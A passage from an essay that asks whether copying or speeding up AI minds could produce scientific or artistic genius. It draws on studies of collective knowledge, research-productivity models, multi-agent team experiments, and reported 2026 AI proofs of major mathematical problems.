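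Derex and Boyd designed the puzzle so that the best remedies required both paths. They cite an earlier experiment in which well-connected groups did better on a different kind of problem, and they warn that very small groups may lose skills outside the laboratory. But some real societies resemble the three pairs. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, the BaYaka, a hunter-gatherer people, use 32 medicinal plants, but researchers found no one who knew all of them. Visits between camps allow this knowledge to spread.

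Copies of the programmer could work in the same way if they took different paths. In three of the 12 partly connected groups, all three pairs chose the same path, which is the number we would expect if each pair had tossed a coin. Copies, however, might all prefer the same path. If each team of copies had a 99 per cent chance of choosing path A, even a hundred separate teams would have a 37 per cent chance of all choosing it. The laboratory could order half of them to take path B, but only if somebody already knew that path B existed.

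Copying also doesn't combine discoveries. If one copy masters path A and another masters path B, the laboratory can make a million of either, but none will know both until one learns from another. Digital minds could learn from each other much faster than people do, because a copy could pause its own work for a year of study while only seconds passed outside.

### How much each extra researcher adds

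The economist Charles Jones proposed a widely used equation for the output of a research community in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

new ideas per year = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^φ.

*L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the amount of existing knowledge, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers produces only 1.4 times as many ideas, and a million researchers produce a thousand times as many as one. The exponent φ is positive if existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find, and negative if new ideas get harder to find because the easiest have already been found.

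Research seems to need more and more people. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chollet argues that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century. One of his explanations is that each generation has more to learn and has to specialise more narrowly. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about the recent slowdown but blames bureaucracy. He also points out that every new person has to start from scratch, whereas knowledge in software can be copied.

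Jones's equation also suggests that speed raises output more than copying does. Running one researcher a hundred times faster produces a hundred times as many ideas per calendar year, because she knows the results of her earlier work when she begins the next piece. If λ is 0.5, a hundred copies at normal speed produce only ten times as many. With enough hardware for a million copies, the laboratory could instead run a thousand copies a thousand times faster and produce about 32,000 times as much as one researcher at normal speed. A single copy running a million times faster would produce even more, as long as it never had to wait for an experiment.

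But the equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so it can't be used to measure what a varied community adds. Any value of λ estimated from human researchers is probably too high for copies, who would duplicate one another's work more often. The equation also adds up ideas of every size, so a thousand times as many ideas might mean a thousand times as many small improvements, without one that changes a field.

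### Teams of agents

Researchers can use language models to test directly whether copies can work together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams. An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as searching the web, and responds to the results. The study covered nine models and six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Each combination used only one model, so the teams were in effect groups of copies.

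They tried four ways of organising a team. In the first, members worked separately and a final step only joined their answers together. In the second, members reported to a coordinator, who divided up the work and checked it. In the third, members debated directly with one another. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. Each team had about the same computing budget as a single agent, so each member could take fewer steps. The table shows how much the worst and best designs changed the score on four sets of tasks.

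| Task | Score of a single agent | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis suits a team because its members can look into different sources at the same time. A single agent searched the news first and then company filings, and didn't search widely enough. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall out of diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, arranged the blocks and made the wall. In a team, a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to make the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

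Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, although the office tasks were a slight exception. On software bugs, every team design did worse than a single agent. Checking reduced the extra work that mistakes cause as they spread. On one measure of this work, teams whose members worked separately scored 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. Final results differed much less, with teams failing only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

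The fixed budget is fair for comparing designs, but a laboratory with a million copies could give each team member as many steps as a single agent. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cooperate better. Even so, the contrast between finance and Minecraft probably applies to research. Copies could divide up the reading and try several approaches at once, but one mind might better handle a long argument in which every step depends on the last.

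Unusual ability can also get lost in a group. Aneesh Pappu and colleagues titled a 2026 paper *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. *AutoScientists* (2026), which is about self-organising agent teams that run long series of experiments, cites it. If teams often hold their experts back, genius would be especially affected, because a member with a revolutionary idea may at first be the only one who believes in it.

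### Who decides what counts as genius

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi thought that creativity depends on other people. In his model, it arises from the interaction of a person, a domain and a field. The domain is a body of knowledge and rules, such as genetics or music. The person produces something new in that domain. The field consists of the teachers, critics, editors and other experts who decide whether the new work becomes part of the domain.

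Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, but biologists largely ignored them until 1900, 16 years after his death. On Csikszentmihalyi's model, the work became creative only when the field accepted it, even though the experiments had not changed. Mendel can be said to have made the discovery in the 1860s, with the field slow to notice, but if genius means changing what others in a field do, he had not yet done that when he died.

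The field can also become a bottleneck. Suppose a million copies of the programmer each write one paper a year, and 10,000 specialists each read 100 papers a year. Even if the specialists read nothing else, each paper would get only one reader on average. The laboratory could use more copies as reviewers, but they would have the same taste as the writers and would miss many of the same mistakes. Different minds may therefore matter as much for judging ideas as for producing them.

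In MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (2019), the philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly goes further and argues that machines cannot have the creativity of a genius, however fast they run. His main example is Schoenberg, who in 1913 conducted a concert in Vienna that ended in a riot and later changed people's understanding of what music is. Kelly accepts that a program could easily rewrite its own rules and produce music just as unfamiliar. But he says listeners came to value Schoenberg's music because they could hear in it a vision of what the world should be. If we know that a piece is only the output of an algorithm, Kelly argues, we can't accept it as anyone's vision, just as we wouldn't consider a monkey that happened to type out *Othello* a great playwright.

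Kelly adds that this radical kind of creativity is "not an 'accelerated' version of quotidian creativity". Oscar Straus, an operetta composer who was at the concert, would not have become Schoenberg by composing faster. This is plausible, but it is an argument only against speed, in people as well as machines. It gives no reason to think a different and better artificial mind couldn't do what Schoenberg did.

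The argument about vision is harder to assess. If a composer published a machine's music under her own name, audiences might find a vision in it and other composers might imitate it. Kelly could say they were mistaken, but the music would still have changed the field. He also grants that a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person would count as human. The copied programmer has the same thoughts and values as the original, so Kelly would have to explain why running them on a computer matters so much. He admits that people may one day regard machines as creative, although he thinks they would degrade themselves by doing so. His conclusion is therefore partly a view about how people ought to treat machines.

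In a separate argument, Kelly imagines a machine that announces a proof of an important theorem. If mathematicians can understand the proof, he says, the machine has not massively surpassed them. If even the best of them can't, it isn't a proof, because proving something means proving it to someone.

The first half of this argument fails because understanding a proof is not the same as finding one. A machine that found a century's worth of theorems in a week would have far surpassed human mathematicians, even if they could follow every proof. The second half depends on what mathematicians are willing to accept, and that can change. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, a computer did billions of calculations that nobody could check by hand. Some experts denied that this was a proof, but most mathematicians now accept the theorem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier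 completed a version of the proof that a proof checker could verify.

Kelly is more persuasive when he separates solving a famous problem from changing mathematics. He compares an AI that found a clever proof of a long-standing problem to AlphaGo, whose victories were impressive but did not change what counted as success. Mathematicians such as Emmy Noether and Alexander Grothendieck, he argues by contrast, introduced new forms of reasoning and convinced others that they were important.

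He makes a similar point about Albert Einstein. Hendrik Lorentz, Henri Poincaré and others had written down the equations of special relativity first, but Einstein gets the credit because he understood what they meant and could explain it to other physicists. A machine would also have to understand its theory and explain it to others. The programmer could spend a subjective century working out how to explain a new theory, but she couldn't rely on her copies to test the explanation, because they would tend to find it convincing whenever she did.

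## What machines have achieved in mathematics, science and the arts

In the autumn of 2026, AI models settled several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. A machine's proof is easier to judge than a talent like Einstein's for explaining a theory, because a computer can check every step. These results are therefore good evidence of what machines can discover, as long as we know how long each model ran, how many attempts it made and what people contributed.

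### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. He suggested that, apart from some trivial exceptions, all the points where it equals zero lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate is wrong by less than about 1.1 million.

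In August 2026, an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude tried to solve the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but it found another result, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised this to 67.2 per cent, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Claude wrote about 31 million tokens over two sessions. All 650 ideas from the first session failed, and in the second it coordinated about 60 subagents working on separate parts of the task. Anthropic didn't expect the technique to lead to a proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

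Three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. Their argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove cases of a similar statement about equations in finite number systems. To count the *N* solutions of an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero *M* times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so

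*N* ≤ *D*/*M*.

The more often the polynomial vanishes at each solution, the tighter the limit becomes. Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the method seemed not to apply to the primes.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and he guided the work to the right version of the full problem. There, he and Claude imitated repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or a million lifts for a sum up to a trillion. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians, and he says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

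His timeline begins on 6 October, with a result OpenAI had just published, and ends on 16 November. But he had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that he hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many copies or attempts the proof needed.

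The psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that people have given the machine too much credit, because the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician and current AI couldn't have found it alone. The failure in August fits this view but doesn't prove it, because the model may have improved by November. A fairer test would give the November model the same six weeks without Alpöge.

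### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a language that lets a computer check a mathematical argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

Checking the proof took about a day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Michael Rubinstein reports that he compiled all 175,187 files and that a second, independently written checker went through the 1,484,729 definitions and statements that the result depends on. Neither check found an error. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports similar results from separate checks. A proof checker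 can't determine whether a theorem states what its author intended, so people also had to confirm that the code proved the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities compared that statement with a version that experts had already vetted, and they certified the proof on 21 November (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Four days later, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a new version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/220 of the original length. Some of the difference is layout, but even a more readable edition, at 300,000 lines, is less than a fiftieth as long as the original. Because a proof checker tests only whether the steps are correct, a fast mind can reach a correct proof by an extremely wasteful route and tidy it up afterwards.

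Mathematicians may read the short version and still not understand why the hypothesis is true. With help from several AI models, Rubinstein has written a guide in more familiar language, whose second draft is 265 pages long. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

### A discovery with no human input

Alpöge's role makes it hard to say how much of the proof was Claude's, but Anthropic reports another discovery in which people played no part until after the main idea. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every possibility takes up to 2^*n* attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*)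 steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that disproves this. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives its running time. Apart from some less important terms, the algorithm takes 2 to the power of a constant times

*n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*).

The fraction that multiplies *n* approaches zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*, but it falls extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still about 0.97 for a puzzle with a million variables, and it reaches 0.1 only when *n* has about 6,000 digits. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods programmers already use.

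Even so, the discovery changed the field. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. They can no longer rely on those arguments.

Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), within days. The paper includes a statement that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. Researchers then helped improve the presentation, and the proof has a version in Lean. The statement doesn't give the number of agents, the run time or the number of earlier failed attempts.

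At about three-quarters of a word per token, fourteen million tokens is 10.5 million words, which a person speaking 150 words a minute could say in about 29 working weeks. Words are a crude measure of thought, and the figure leaves out everything the model learned in training. But if the comparison is roughly right, the discovery took less than a year of thought by a mind that was already very good at mathematics, far less than the thousand years of thought that Bostrom imagined a fast mind fitting into a day.

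The idea also turned out to be within reach of human experts. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, and a month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another. All three had a great advantage because they already knew the hypothesis was false. Before October, a researcher who believed the hypothesis had little reason to spend years looking for an algorithm that probably didn't exist. Copies of a model can explore such unpromising directions cheaply and without risking anyone's career. This may be one of the ways amplification helps most.

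Two companies' models reached the same result at almost the same time, much as Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus. Recent work may have made the discovery easy to reach, or models from different companies may generate similar ideas.

### A new construction and a three-day run

Much of this success might come from connecting known ideas. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT, for instance, cites work on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that seems to have little to do with logic puzzles. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October, is better evidence that models can produce ideas that don't come from connecting known ones.

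A unique game is a list of rules, each linking two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that it is extremely hard to tell a game in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from one in which hardly any can. This has consequences for many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. A known method always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that improving on that guarantee is as hard as telling the two kinds of game apart.

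Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is one person's early judgement, but her experience made her unusually well placed to recognise a familiar idea. OpenAI's model also proved the conjecture in Lean.

The proof was part of a much larger release. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow counts 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems. He adds that the model solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it received, so OpenAI must have given it more than 3,700. These figures don't show how many attempts the Unique Games proof took.

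Copying clearly helped here, by allowing work on many problems at once rather than by setting a million copies to work on one. A mathematician who tried one problem a year for 40 years, with a 10 per cent chance each time, would expect to solve four. A company that can work on thousands of problems at once will solve hundreds at the same success rate. But 10 per cent is an extraordinarily high rate for problems this difficult. If an average programmer's chance were one in a million, copies of that programmer would almost certainly have solved none of the same problems.

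In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture using its own research system and an Anthropic model that isn't public. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider, the system found the proof on the third day of a run, which shows how quickly a model can work. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

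OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, took about as long. The problem is to determine whether a smoothly flowing fluid always stays smooth under the standard equations. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that the company's agents reached a proposed solution in 88 hours, but stresses that human research came before it. Williams notes that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster were already working on a rival proof. Many agents working at once can fit years of effort into three or four days.

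Fortnow still thinks that AI won't invent the techniques needed to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. He could be right, although he admits he has underestimated AI before. In 2022 he thought it was a long way from checking the informal proofs in his papers, and he didn't imagine that within five years it would find the proofs itself.

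### How much of this was amplification

None of these results isolates the effect of speed, memory or copying, because the models were also better trained than earlier ones. By the second attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, in November, Claude had Alpöge's guidance, could use the results OpenAI had published in October, and may have been a better model. The amount of thinking doesn't explain which attempts succeeded either. The failed attempt in August used more than twice as many tokens as the successful one on 3-SAT, though the Riemann hypothesis may be a harder problem.

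Fermat's Last Theorem is a clearer example of speed. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, and in 2024 mathematicians began translating it into Lean, which they expected to take several years. According to Anthropic, Claude produced a complete version in 11 days, working largely on its own. This was an enormous amount of skilled work, but the main ideas were already Wiles's. Claude's work resembles the 36 million lines of code that Chiang expected from a fast and tireless programmer.

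Better comparisons keep the model the same and change only how it is used. In 2025, Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models suggest changes to a computer program and an automatic test scores each new version. The best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices in 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. The results were clearly worse when the researchers made the models start from the original program every time, so that no attempt could build on an earlier one. They were also worse when the researchers kept the method the same but used only a smaller language model.

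Another Google system, the AI co-scientist, tests something similar in biology, where nobody can score an idea automatically. Several agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Google reported in 2025 that the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system used more computing power. But the system rated its own ideas, so part of the improvement may have been in producing ideas that suited its way of rating them.

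One of the co-scientist's hypotheses matched a then-unpublished discovery by José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London. They had spent years studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and had found that the DNA takes tails from different viruses, which let it enter different bacteria. The co-scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. However, the researchers had chosen the question and given the system an earlier paper of theirs about DNA that takes tails from viruses. The co-scientist's contribution was therefore much smaller than the whole project, and only the team's experiments could show that the explanation was right.

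### Solving a problem and understanding it

In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. Solving a problem, they said, is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

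Williams quotes an interview from that March in which Tao explained the connection between the two. Mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them, or that someone has to find an unexpected link between two areas. If a machine solved one without doing either, the solution would be worth much less than people had hoped. Marcus says he hasn't heard of any new techniques or concepts in the Riemann proof. But Williams thinks the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to know yet, and Alpöge's account of the theta lifts suggests that the proof contains at least one surprising idea.

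A person can also follow a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow remembers spending many hours as a graduate student checking every step of a difficult manuscript. When he began to present it, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow "had nothing". He points out that people often write badly too, and that important results sometimes get a clear proof only years later.

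The medallists' argument is a strong account of what mathematicians want, but it doesn't show that machines can't supply it. O'Donnell wrote a readable version of the 3-SAT argument within days, so a machine's discovery can lead quickly to human understanding. But the written-out Riemann proof ran to 250,000 pages and is close to the kind of mathematics that Ruelle feared. If genius means changing what others in a field do, the 3-SAT result already qualifies better than the Riemann proof, even though the Riemann problem is far more famous.

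A related disagreement is about whether success in mathematics will spread to other fields. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Marcus makes the same point, noting that medicine and business have nothing like Lean and its library of more than two million lines of mathematics, which people wrote over many years. He compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which didn't lead to much outside chess.

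The comparison with Deep Blue seems too pessimistic, since one company's general-purpose models have contributed to number theory, computer science and cryptography, while Deep Blue could only play chess. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. He largely agrees with Kapoor and his colleagues about where machines are strong, but disagrees with them about how much of the world can be tested.

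### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that is closer to what people usually mean by genius. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The theory explains gravity as the curving of space and time. To find it, Einstein had to change the basic concepts of physics, while the autumn's proofs answered questions that mathematicians had already stated exactly.

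The test would suit the study of amplification very well because the researchers could run the same model for longer, give it a larger workspace or make a thousand copies, changing only one of these at a time. They could also judge the results, because a good answer should explain why Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, an anomaly astronomers had measured long before 1911.

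The choice of cutoff year matters a great deal. By 1911, Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and had predicted that gravity bends light. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the mathematics of curved spaces. A model that finished the theory from there would have done something remarkable, but it would have started with several of Einstein's own ideas. A 1904 cutoff would be much more demanding because it would also exclude special relativity. The researchers would also have to avoid giving hints, since even asking whether gravity might be a kind of geometry would give away the most important part of the theory.

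Getting enough text is the hardest requirement. Daniel Göttlich and colleagues, at the universities of Zurich and Cologne, have trained a model called Ranke-4B for historical research, in versions whose knowledge ends in 1913 or later years. It has four billion parameters and was trained on about 80 billion tokens, which makes it far smaller than the models that do research in mathematics. If such a model failed to find general relativity, it might be because it wasn't good enough at physics, and running it a million times faster wouldn't show what a stronger mind with the same knowledge could do.

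### Writers and artists

In the arts, researchers usually compare models with people on short tasks. A study by Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, compared models with 100,000 people at naming ten words as different in meaning as possible. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any model, and the top tenth were further ahead. The most skilled human writers also outperformed the models in tests of haiku, film synopses and very short stories.

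Increasing the randomness in GPT-4's choice of words raised its score on the word task. But computers can easily produce unrelated words, and doing so doesn't show that they can write a good poem. The models tested are also at least two years old. Even if newer ones have outscored the top tenth of people, that would be weak evidence of genius, because the top tenth includes 100,000 people in every million.

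In a more demanding test in 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked several leading models and writers with postgraduate training to produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing for both its quality and its closeness to the author's style.

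The researchers then trained a separate version of ChatGPT on each author's complete works, and the experts now preferred the machine's passages on both measures, especially style. The median cost was only $81 per author. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that practice can change what a model produces, because the model's basic design stayed the same. But the models learned from authors who had already developed distinctive styles, so the experiment didn't test the ability to invent one, and 450-word passages can't show whether a writer could sustain a novel.

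Machines have done less well with images. In a 2025 study by Silvia Rondini and colleagues, 255 people judged the creativity of pictures by artists, people without artistic training, and an image-generating model. They rated the artists' pictures most creative, followed by those of the untrained people. The model's pictures scored close behind when it worked from human ideas, and much lower when it had little guidance. The ranking might change with a newer model.
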